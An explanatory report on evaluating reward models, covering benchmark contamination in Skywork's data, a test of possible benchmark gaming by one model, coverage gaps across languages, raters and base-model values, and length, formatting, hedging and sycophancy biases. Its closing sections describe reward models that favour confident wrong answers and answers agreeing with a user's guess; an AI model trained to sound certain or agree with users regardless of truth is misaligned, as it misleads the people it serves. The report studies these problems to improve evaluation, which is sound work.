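Leading models scored around 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter v0.2 model fell from 94.3 to 75.3, and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model from 93.9 to 76.7. By the calculation above, going from two answers to four would lower these scores no further than about 83, so the new items must also be harder for these models.

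Some developers had probably also tuned their models to the first benchmark. Malik and colleagues suggest such tuning as a possible reason why scores on the two versions correlate less closely for outside models than for models they had trained themselves. Similarly, the *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper reports that models improving from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench often didn't improve on other benchmarks, and that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or very similar training data.

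Skywork's main V2 model leads the published ranking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a score of 86.5 for V2-40M, which isn't in the ranking, 2.4 points above the leader. These scores are averages, and results vary widely by category. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8 on math, 12 points more than the leader, but 80.5 on Focus, 18 points less. Only six of the 21 ranked models score above 50 on precise instruction following.

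The ranking dates from 2025 and includes none of today's frontier models, some of which would probably score higher as judges. Ai2's staff add models to its online leaderboard, *reward-bench*. A Stanford database has item-by-item results for 188 models on Malik and colleagues' benchmark and, as of August 2026, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects reported results, had a score of 92.1 with no model name attached, so nobody can check it.

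### The overlap in Skywork's first dataset

In fall 2024, Nathan Lambert compared the prompts in Skywork's public training data with those in RewardBench and counted any shared run of seven words as a match. The counts in his *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* add up to 673 matching RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the benchmark. More than half of the prompts in the math subset had a match.

Lambert thinks the overlap was unintentional. Skywork had included data from Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty conversation and has it generate the user's message. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had generated these prompts, and some of them began with exactly the same words as prompts in RewardBench. Lambert's best guess is that Meta had trained Llama on the RewardBench prompts. If so, the test items reached Skywork's preference dataset through Llama.

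Skywork removed the 4,957 overlapping pairs, about 6% of its data, published them separately and retrained its models. The larger model's RewardBench score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller one's from 92.5 to 93.1. These results give no sign that the overlap had inflated the scores, although changes this small could easily be chance. Having seen a benchmark prompt in training helps a model less than having seen the answers, because the benchmark tests whether the model can pick the better of two particular answers.

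Lambert could find the problem with a short script because Skywork had published its data. Ai2 then added a flag to its leaderboard for models known to have trained on the dataset. The data for Skywork's V2 models is not public, so nobody outside the company can run the same script on it.

### Wang's test of the V2 models

Zhilin Wang looked for contamination in another way. Wang is first author of the paper on HelpSteer2, the dataset behind NVIDIA's 2024 reward models, which are open-data competitors to Skywork's. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (July 2025), Wang found it suspicious that V2-40M made large gains on all seven benchmarks, even though some of them barely correlate with each other. The gain on JudgeBench stood out most because its questions favor models that reason at length, and V2-40M gives a score without reasoning first.

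Each knowledge question in JudgeBench ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in KKKKK, probably to make answers easier for software to read. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, which still gave the chosen letter once. The instruction has nothing to do with the question, so a reward model that judges the substance should do about as well without it.

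| Skywork model | Original accuracy | After the deletion | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2-40M (Llama 3.1 8B) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| v0.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

Every model did worse, so the repeated letters help reward models in general, perhaps by making the final answer easy to spot. But V2-40M lost far more than the others and ended up below the ordinary V2 model. The two started from the same base and differ mainly in that V2-40M was also trained on 14 million extra pairs whose labels Skywork had flipped, so those pairs are the most likely source of the problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* says the team did not verify them thoroughly.

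The test has only 154 items, so each is worth 0.65 points. V2-40M had a net loss of 21 items, and the ordinary V2 model had a net loss of 7. If every changed verdict went from right to wrong, the difference between the models would be nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But rewording usually also turns some wrong verdicts right, and Wang reports only the net result. If each model had ten such gains, the difference would be less than two standard errors.

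Even a real difference would show only that V2-40M depends unusually heavily on JudgeBench's format. It wouldn't show that Skywork trained on JudgeBench items, let alone on purpose, because the extra pairs could have included the same instruction from another source. Wang calls the test imperfect and says V2-40M is "possibly (but not definitively)" a case of gaming the benchmark.

Other evidence suggests that much of the V2 models' improvement is real. Ai2 released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, a month before Wang's post, and most of its prompts had never been public. V2-40M still scored about ten points higher on it than the best earlier scalar classifiers.

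### Skywork's evidence

The March 2026 revision of *Skywork-Reward-V2* doesn't mention Wang's test, but it addresses some of the same issues. Skywork first removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, a looser filter than Lambert's seven-word rule. It later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, and used a Qwen3 model to check the matches for false positives. Skywork concluded that none of the newly found matches was real contamination.

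The second search is strict enough to catch light paraphrases, but it would miss a complete rewrite of a question. It is less convincing on the problem Wang found. The main sentence of the deleted instruction is 15 words long, so the first filter should have flagged any training prompt that contained it. Skywork says that about 23% of the pairs flagged in that round were false alarms. If some of those shared only the instruction with JudgeBench, Skywork may reasonably have kept them, and the model could have learned the format from them. The list of flagged pairs would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't include it.

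Wang had also complained that Skywork never trained a policy with its reward models. The revision reports that policies trained with V2 models did better on chat benchmarks than those trained with older Skywork models. It also reports that the main V2 model agreed with people on 81% of a private test set, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Neither experiment includes V2-40M, so they don't address Wang's doubts about that model.

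### Why openness can be a disadvantage

Wang's larger argument is that choosing reward models by benchmark score alone favors developers who keep their training data private. They can tune a model to the benchmarks with little risk of exposure, whereas anyone can search published data for test items. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for quality, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Developers who work openly may likewise stop releasing reward models.

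Wang gives no evidence that anyone has stopped publishing preference data, and NVIDIA has continued to do so. But Skywork's history fits the argument. Its open dataset led to a public contamination finding and a flag on the leaderboard, and Skywork kept its next dataset private. It may have had other reasons for doing so, but licensing doesn't seem to be one, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the data as public pairs whose licenses allow redistribution.

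*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* proposes three remedies. The easiest is for leaderboards to label each model as open-source (with data), open-weight or closed. Unlike a contamination flag, this label gives developers no reason to hide their data. But it doesn't detect contamination. Skywork's first dataset was open, and still nobody noticed the overlap until Lambert ran a script. Even a model with fully open preference data usually starts from a base model whose training data is secret. RewardBench prompts probably got into Magpie this way.

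Hidden test sets would protect better against both accidental and deliberate contamination. They especially suit downloadable reward models, because the organizer can run the model on its own computers without sending the questions to the developer. But nobody else can examine the questions. Wang could discover the effect of the repeated letters only because JudgeBench is public. An organizer could publish part of a test and hide the rest, then treat a much higher score on the public part as a sign of possible contamination.

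A related idea is to choose the test items only after developers have finished their models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) starts from a large pool of unlabeled prompts and picks the answers on which two reward models disagree most. This saves labeling effort, and developers can't know in advance which items will count. But two models with the same flaw will agree, so the method would tend to miss it, which matters because many leading models share training data.

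The third remedy is to train the same policy with each reward model and test the results, since memorized test items would not help a reward model there. Wang considers this very resource-intensive. Malik and colleagues trained policies with only 17 reward models, compared with 113 in their best-of-N tests. They also found that a reward model's lineage affected the results, so the choice of common policy would favor some models over others. The organizer would also have to test the policy's safety separately. For now, labels are worth adopting everywhere because they require almost no resources, and a partly hidden test seems the best use of a modest budget.

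### What makes a score checkable

The most useful thing a developer can publish is the exact training data for the released weights. A description is a poor substitute because it may not match the data used. The revised *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models that helped label the preference pairs, but OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, a month after the V2 models came out. At least part of the paper must therefore describe a later version of the data than the one used to train the released models.

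A statement that the training data is "decontaminated" means little unless the developer explains the method. Readers need to know which benchmarks the developer checked, how much consecutive text had to match, whether the search covered answers as well as prompts, and what the developer did with any matches. A developer that can't publish the full dataset could still publish the flagged pairs, including those it kept.

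Text matching can't detect every way of fitting a model to a benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* advises developers to watch benchmark scores as they add data and to stop when the gains become small. A developer who does this is using the benchmark to make training decisions, so the final score will tend to be too high even if the training data contains no test items. Developers should therefore disclose which benchmarks they consulted during development and how many models they trained before choosing one.

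A release has to include its evaluation code because scoring conventions can change which model ranks higher. Skywork averaged JudgeBench's four subjects equally, which gives V2-40M a score of 83.4, lower than the 86.2 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting. The official method counts every item equally, which gives more weight to knowledge questions, Skywork's strongest subject relative to o3-mini. By that method, Wang measured 82 for V2-40M, ahead of o3-mini's 80.9. For generative reward models, the release also has to include the prompt. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each of these models and reported the better result.

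Publishing the score of every answer would let others find the cause when results don't match. Skywork reports 76.6 for its main V2 model on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, but Wang measured 74.7 before deleting anything. The difference is three items, and anyone with both sets of scores could identify them.

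## Which prompts, responses, languages and values does a reward model cover?

A reward model returns a score for any text, including kinds of text missing from its preference data. On those inputs, the score depends on features that happened to correlate with the preferred answers and on what the base language model had already learned. Distribution coverage is how closely the training data and the tests resemble the inputs a user will score. It has four axes: prompt subjects, the models that wrote the answers, languages, and the people or models that supplied the labels.

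### Subjects and specialist domains

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a Llama model to sort the prompts in four general open preference datasets by task type. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of each dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%. Such data contain few examples of what makes a plan good, so a reward model trained on them may reward plans for qualities that make factual answers good, such as completeness.

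The ranking of reward models can reverse on specialist work. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 118 cases of cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured form of psychotherapy, with six sessions each. The right answer is the counselor's reply in the source. Language models wrote the wrong answers, under instructions to include a subtle fault that therapy clients have complained about, such as judging the client.

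| Model | RewardBench 2 | Counseling, two answers | Counseling, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 73.1 | 45.6 |
| Ai2 RewardBench 2 model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 72.8 | 86.5 | 67.0 |

Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference must come from their preference data or training. Skywork's smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters and a Qwen base, also beat the 8-billion-parameter one on counseling.

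Three licensed practitioners chose the labeled answer in 86%, 92% and 94% of 200 sampled pairs, so most labels are sound. But the right and wrong answers come from different kinds of writers, so a reward model that favors the polished prose of chatbots would score lower on these pairs even if it judged counseling well.

*PRMB* also gives results by therapeutic task. Six leading models averaged more than 76% on summarizing and on assigning homework, but about 65% on setting an agenda.

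An average across several qualities can hide a gap in safety. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its internal state to recognize one quality at a time. With UltraRM-13B, the classifier was right 74.5% of the time on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness, with two labels to choose from. The classifier for another reward model also scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, so both may have given the more common label every time. The classifier for an ordinary Llama 2 chat model reached 78.1% on harmlessness, yet UltraRM had the higher average across six qualities. This method measures what information is easy to extract from a reward model, which may differ from what its scores reflect.

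### The models that wrote the answers

During training, a reward model scores answers from a policy that probably wrote none of its preference data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how much reward models depend on who wrote an answer. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. Their measure of memorization is

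$$\text{memorization} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pair held out})$$

where $P(\text{correct})$ is the average probability that the reward models gave to the label. A pair that gets 0.9 when it is in the training data and 0.4 when it isn't has a memorization score of 0.5. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these figures from features of each pair and calculated how much each feature contributed.

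In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, the chatbot's identity was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned the styles of the chatbots people usually liked. When a person preferred an answer from a less popular chatbot, the reward models did much worse on pairs they hadn't seen in training.

Some of this learning is legitimate, because the chatbots that the reward models favored were also the ones people preferred on average. It causes errors when a policy writes a bad answer in the style of a popular chatbot, or a good answer in the style of an unpopular one. The study reports associations and doesn't establish causes, and its estimates are noisy because they rest on five held-out runs per pair. A smaller repeat with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on answers from models absent from the training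 data, which any developer who recorded which model wrote each answer can do.

### Languages

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. People checked the translations and removed items with serious errors or ideas specific to English. General language models used as judges scored 3% lower on average in these languages than in English, while classifiers scored more than 8% lower. One classifier, URM-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 79.8 in Spanish but 64.0 in Hebrew, whereas GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9 and 85.2 in every language.

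Part of the loss comes from the translations, since replacing a weaker translation system with Google's raised scores by 1 to 3 points. Most labels still applied after translation. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 80% to 87% of them at first, and with 94% to 98% after the team refined the items. But the refinement included discussing disagreements with these same speakers, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

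A reward model can rank answers accurately within each language and still score some languages higher than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared scores for the same items in translation and found that reward models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text). Skywork's 8-billion-parameter v0.2 model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly. But when the researchers set one threshold for all languages, at the median score, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One answer that accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

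The training loss doesn't prevent this, since the translations are different prompts. A safety filter with a single cutoff, or a data filter that keeps the highest-scoring answers overall, would therefore favor some languages over others. Separate cutoffs for each language help only if the software identifies the language correctly. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labeled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* describes the test items as professionally translated by people, but this doesn't match Gureja and colleagues' account, so differences in machine translation quality could explain some of the shift.

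Translated American prompts also can't test knowledge of other cultures. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, with four answers each. Language models wrote the wrong answers using reference material that didn't match the culture in question. Of the ten leading models, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was the best in English (77.5) and the worst in Vietnamese (64.3). Qwen3-235B, a general model used as a judge, scored 71.5 in English and had the best Vietnamese score (78.4). A developer building for Vietnam who relied on the English scores would choose the wrong model. Questions about values, drawn from the World Values Survey, were the hardest. The test also accepts only one right answer per culture for each question, which leaves out disagreement within a culture.

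### The people and models that supplied the labels

If 60% of raters prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a long one, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the short answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. That gap correctly reflects the split among raters, but best-of-N would give every user the short answer. If the developer had recruited different raters, every user might get the long one.

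Most datasets don't show how common such disagreements are. Djuhera and colleagues rescored five datasets with a separate reward model, which agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of them. It agreed more often on the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because bugs are easier to spot. They treat disagreement as a sign of a bad label, but the reward model could equally be wrong, or the two answers could be about equally good. Having several people label the same pairs would help distinguish these cases.

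*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that belong to one person. For each of 2,830 questions where a dataset lists what the user wanted from an answer, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated the two kinds about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on average for fit to the user. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash itself, scored 72% to 76% depending on the subject.

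The main test behind these scores gave the reward models no information about the user, so the scores mostly measure how closely one person's wishes match what people in general like. A reward model can't learn which style a particular user wants from general preference data, however much of it there is. The models also had another clue, because annotators rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones). *RMGAP* (2026) varied only the style of the answers, not their correctness, and the best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs.

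How a developer recruits raters can also matter. In the second dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with that level of education. The paper concludes that the reward models memorized a trait of these raters. But the models had no data on who the raters were, and the same pattern would appear if this group's preferences were harder to predict from everyone else's. In either case, the overall accuracy doesn't reveal the poor results for this group.

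### Values inherited from the base model

Two reward models trained on the same preference data can favor different values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on exhaustive token search, which scores and ranks every token in the model's vocabulary as the complete answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study used this method on two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest.

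To check whether this pattern was general, the researchers tested ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and word lists that psychologists had validated. The lists cover "agency" (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and "communion" (relationships, as in "friends" and "love"). On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and reversed on the negative prompts. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

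The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, even before any instruction training. The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Because a reward changes a policy's odds between answers in a known way, one can work backward from two policies to the reward that would turn one into the other. It is proportional to the difference in log probability. Very rare tokens produce huge but meaningless differences, so the researchers weighted each token by its average probability:

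$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. In a test with a Gemma model trained to favor ten words about authority, the measure ranked all ten at the top. It also scored "Freedom" above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models with identical data and settings. With Skywork's v0.2 data (about 77,000 pairs), the difference between the two shrank early in training, leveled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data reduced the difference, and they estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That amount wasn't enough for a Qwen-based model, which favored communion even more than Gemma did. A large gap also remained between Gemma-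 and Llama-based models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

The experiments are good evidence that base models have a lasting effect on reward scores. They don't show how much of that effect carries over to a policy, because they included no policy training and most real answers are longer than one word. They also didn't test training on anything close to the 26 million preference pairs used for Skywork's V2 models.

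The base model also affects benchmark results. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size raised RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently better. The base model's stage of training also mattered. A reward model trained from the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, and one trained from a version fine-tuned on example conversations scored 84.2. Further alignment training before reward modeling lowered scores by 3% to 5%. HelpSteer2 is small, so the base model may matter less with more preference data. A developer who switched from Llama to Gemma for the higher score would also get a reward model with different values, which RewardBench doesn't measure.

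### What a coverage statement should contain

A developer can publish a useful coverage statement without releasing a single preference pair. Keeping the data private mainly limits what others can verify.

| Item | What to publish | What readers can't check without the data |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Number of pairs by subject, language, answer-writing model and source of labels | Whether the counts are right |
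| Results by slice | Accuracy and number of test items for each slice, including answer-writing models and rater groups held out of training | Whether the held-out items are really new |
| Raters | Instructions, recruitment and agreement rates by subject, or the model and prompt that produced the labels | Whether the labels follow the instructions |
| Base model | Exact version and training stage, which also lets users compare its lineage with their policy's | Nothing, if the base model is public |
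| Untested inputs | A list of specific languages, subjects and conversation types | Whether the training data covers any of them |

The composition table takes little work to produce, since a language model can sort the prompts, as it did for Djuhera and colleagues. Agreement rates require more than one label per pair. A developer who collected only one can have new raters label a sample, as the *PRMB* team did with 200 pairs. With a sample that size, an agreement rate of 84% is accurate to within about five points. If a group of raters is so small that its members could be identified, the developer should merge it with another before publishing.

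A release should list untested inputs more specifically than NVIDIA's one-line warning about non-English languages does. For example, a developer could write, "We trained on Korean but tested only in English, and we ran no tests on medical advice or on conversations longer than ten turns." Users would then know what to test before relying on the scores.

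## How much do length and style change the score?

Longer answers are often better, so a reward model that has mostly learned to reward length can look accurate. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), now mainly of historical interest, tested how much a policy could improve when trained on length alone. The researchers used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama policies, some with ordinary reward models and others with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, language models acting as judges preferred the length-trained policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with a reward model. On a set of dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain these results. When the researchers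 picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though they were longer on average than the length-trained policy's.

### Three ways to measure the effect

The easiest measure is the pooled correlation between length and score across all the answers in a dataset. The within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for the answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Edited pairs take more work because someone has to change the length or style of an answer while keeping its correctness fixed, then check whether the score or the ranking changes.

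The two correlations can disagree completely, as in this example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3.0 |
| A | 200 | 4.0 |
| B | 300 | 2.5 |
| B | 400 | 3.5 |

The average length is 250 words and the average score is 3.25. Multiplying each answer's difference from the average length by its difference from the average score gives 37.5, −37.5, −37.5 and 37.5, which add up to zero, so the pooled correlation is zero. But on both prompts the longer answer scores one point higher, so the within-prompt correlation is +1 and best-of-N would always pick the longer answer.

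The pooled figure hides this because prompt B has longer answers and lower scores. Scores on different prompts need not be comparable, so B's lower scores may mean nothing. Pooling can also suggest a length effect that isn't there. If essay requests, which get longer answers, happened to get higher scores than factual questions, the pooled correlation would be positive even for a reward model that ignored length when comparing answers to the same prompt.

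A within-prompt correlation is more relevant to best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that length caused the higher score, since the longer answers may also have been more complete. Edited pairs can separate length from completeness if the edit changes nothing else important.

### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built edited pairs for 1,327 prompts in chat, math, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For chat, the researchers had it insert a factual error into a right answer. For math and code, they sampled answers until they had a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown formatting from each answer and, in a further step, summarized it. This gives three versions of each answer and nine comparisons per prompt:

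| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In one example, padding changed a reward model's score more than correctness did. The model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" instead. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19 points, to 4.66.

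| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's first 8B model (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | +42.4 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | +24.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | +35.5 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | +21.8 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | +10.5 |

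Skywork's first model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than chance on Hard items, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate presentation. In math it got only 28.4% of them right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports much better Hard scores for Skywork's V2 models, though the 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen scored 16 points lower than the one built on Llama.

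The sign in the last column matters as much as the size. SOLAR, a chat model whose own probabilities serve as the score, does better when the right answer is plainer. Reward models that deduct points for verbosity can err in the same direction. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) explains that on Easy items, where the right answer is longer, the deduction can outweigh the points for correctness.

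The difference in length between detailed and concise answers also varies by subject. In chat, the detailed right answers average 351 tokens and the concise ones 40, but in code the averages are 628 and 503. A model equally sensitive to length in every subject would therefore show a bigger drop in chat. Publishing all nine comparisons for each subject would help, because comparing concise answers with detailed ones tests the effect of length, while comparing detailed answers with their Markdown versions mostly tests the effect of formatting.

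Style can also lead reward models to disagree with people. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected human votes in which the person preferred the shorter, less formatted answer. Four of five reward models agreed with fewer than 37% of these votes. Skywork's V2 model based on Qwen3 1.7B agreed with 22.9%, although it scores about 60% on RM-Bench's Hard items. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the votes. People usually prefer the longer answer, so a reward model that had learned the average taste perfectly would still do badly on a test made up only of exceptions. A fair test would also include votes for the longer answer and report the agreement rate for each group.

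### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that contained a formatting feature, removed only that feature, and counted how often a judge preferred the original. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A judge unaffected by the feature should prefer the original about half the time.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
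|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| Skywork-Critic (generative) | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% |

A single "style bias" score would be uninformative for a model like FsfairX, which strongly favors bold text and strongly penalizes emojis. OffsetBias, which is FsfairX after further training on data meant to remove several other biases, favors bold text less and lists more. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that correcting one feature at a time generally risks such shifts.

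These percentages show how consistent a preference is, not how strong. The two answers have the same content, so even a bonus of 0.01 points for bold text would produce a figure near 100% if the model always gave it. A developer should also publish the average score gap, along with the typical gap between a right and a wrong answer. A bonus for bold text that is a tenth of the typical gap would rarely change which answer wins. And 50% isn't always ideal. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and people in the voting data that Zhang and colleagues examined chose answers with lists somewhat more often.

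Very little data can create such a preference. The researchers started with about 71,600 preference pairs, removed those with bold text or lists, and trained a reward model that preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the better answer had a list and the worse one was the same answer without it. Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained with the biased reward models used more bold text and lists, especially when they kept generating new answers during training. Even an honest description of the training data would probably not mention 100 pairs out of 71,600, so only a test of the finished model would reveal the problem.

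In one experiment, deleting every pair that contains the format removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy on RewardBench's safety section from 83.1% to 75.5%. Training a separate output to absorb the effect of formatting, and then ignoring that output, worked better. It brought the preferences for bold text and lists close to 50% with almost no loss on RewardBench.

### Length in newer reward models

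In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from Skywork's V2 series, Ai2's RewardBench 2 model and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, they had a Llama model write a right answer and a wrong answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same Llama model then padded the right answer to about 477 words. If length didn't matter, the reward models would prefer the right answer as often after padding as before.

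| Reward model | Accuracy, short right answer | Accuracy, padded right answer | Change | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt correlation, chat prompts | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
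| Ai2 RewardBench 2 model | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |

The DeBERTa model has the classic bias toward longer answers. It does no better than guessing when the answers are of similar length, and seems accurate only when the right answer is much longer. The four newer models are biased toward shorter answers. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove length bias from the training data went too far.

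It is reasonable to score a padded answer lower, since few people want 477 words on a grade-school problem, but ranking it below a wrong answer is an error. Some of the drop in score may also be deserved, because an 8-billion-parameter model can introduce mistakes while padding a solution.

The three kinds of measurement give different impressions of the same model. By the pooled correlation, all five models favor long answers. The within-prompt correlations of the newer models are small, and Ai2's is slightly negative on chat prompts. Only the edited pairs show the large penalty in math, probably because a policy's usual answers to a question differ less in length than the padded and unpadded versions do. The prompts also differ between columns, so the measurements don't contradict each other. But a model card that gave only the pooled figure would lead users to expect the wrong error in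 math.

### Hedging, answer order, agreement and model style

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on four sets of math, knowledge and reasoning questions. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer ones. The reward models also tended to score confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Skywork's main V2 model gave the hedged version of a wrong math answer the higher score less than 1% of the time. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it is right, a safety problem that a benchmark of correct answers wouldn't reveal.

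When a question listed several possible answers in a sentence, their order affected all five models. The newer models did better if the right answer came first, and the DeBERTa model did better if it came last. For Skywork's main V2 model, the gap was 24 points on math questions and 2 points on general knowledge.

To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, the researchers added a guess to the question, such as "I think the answer is 12." They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the guess. When the guess was wrong, the reward models preferred the answer that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. The rate was 58% for Ai2's model and 31% for Skywork's main V2 model.

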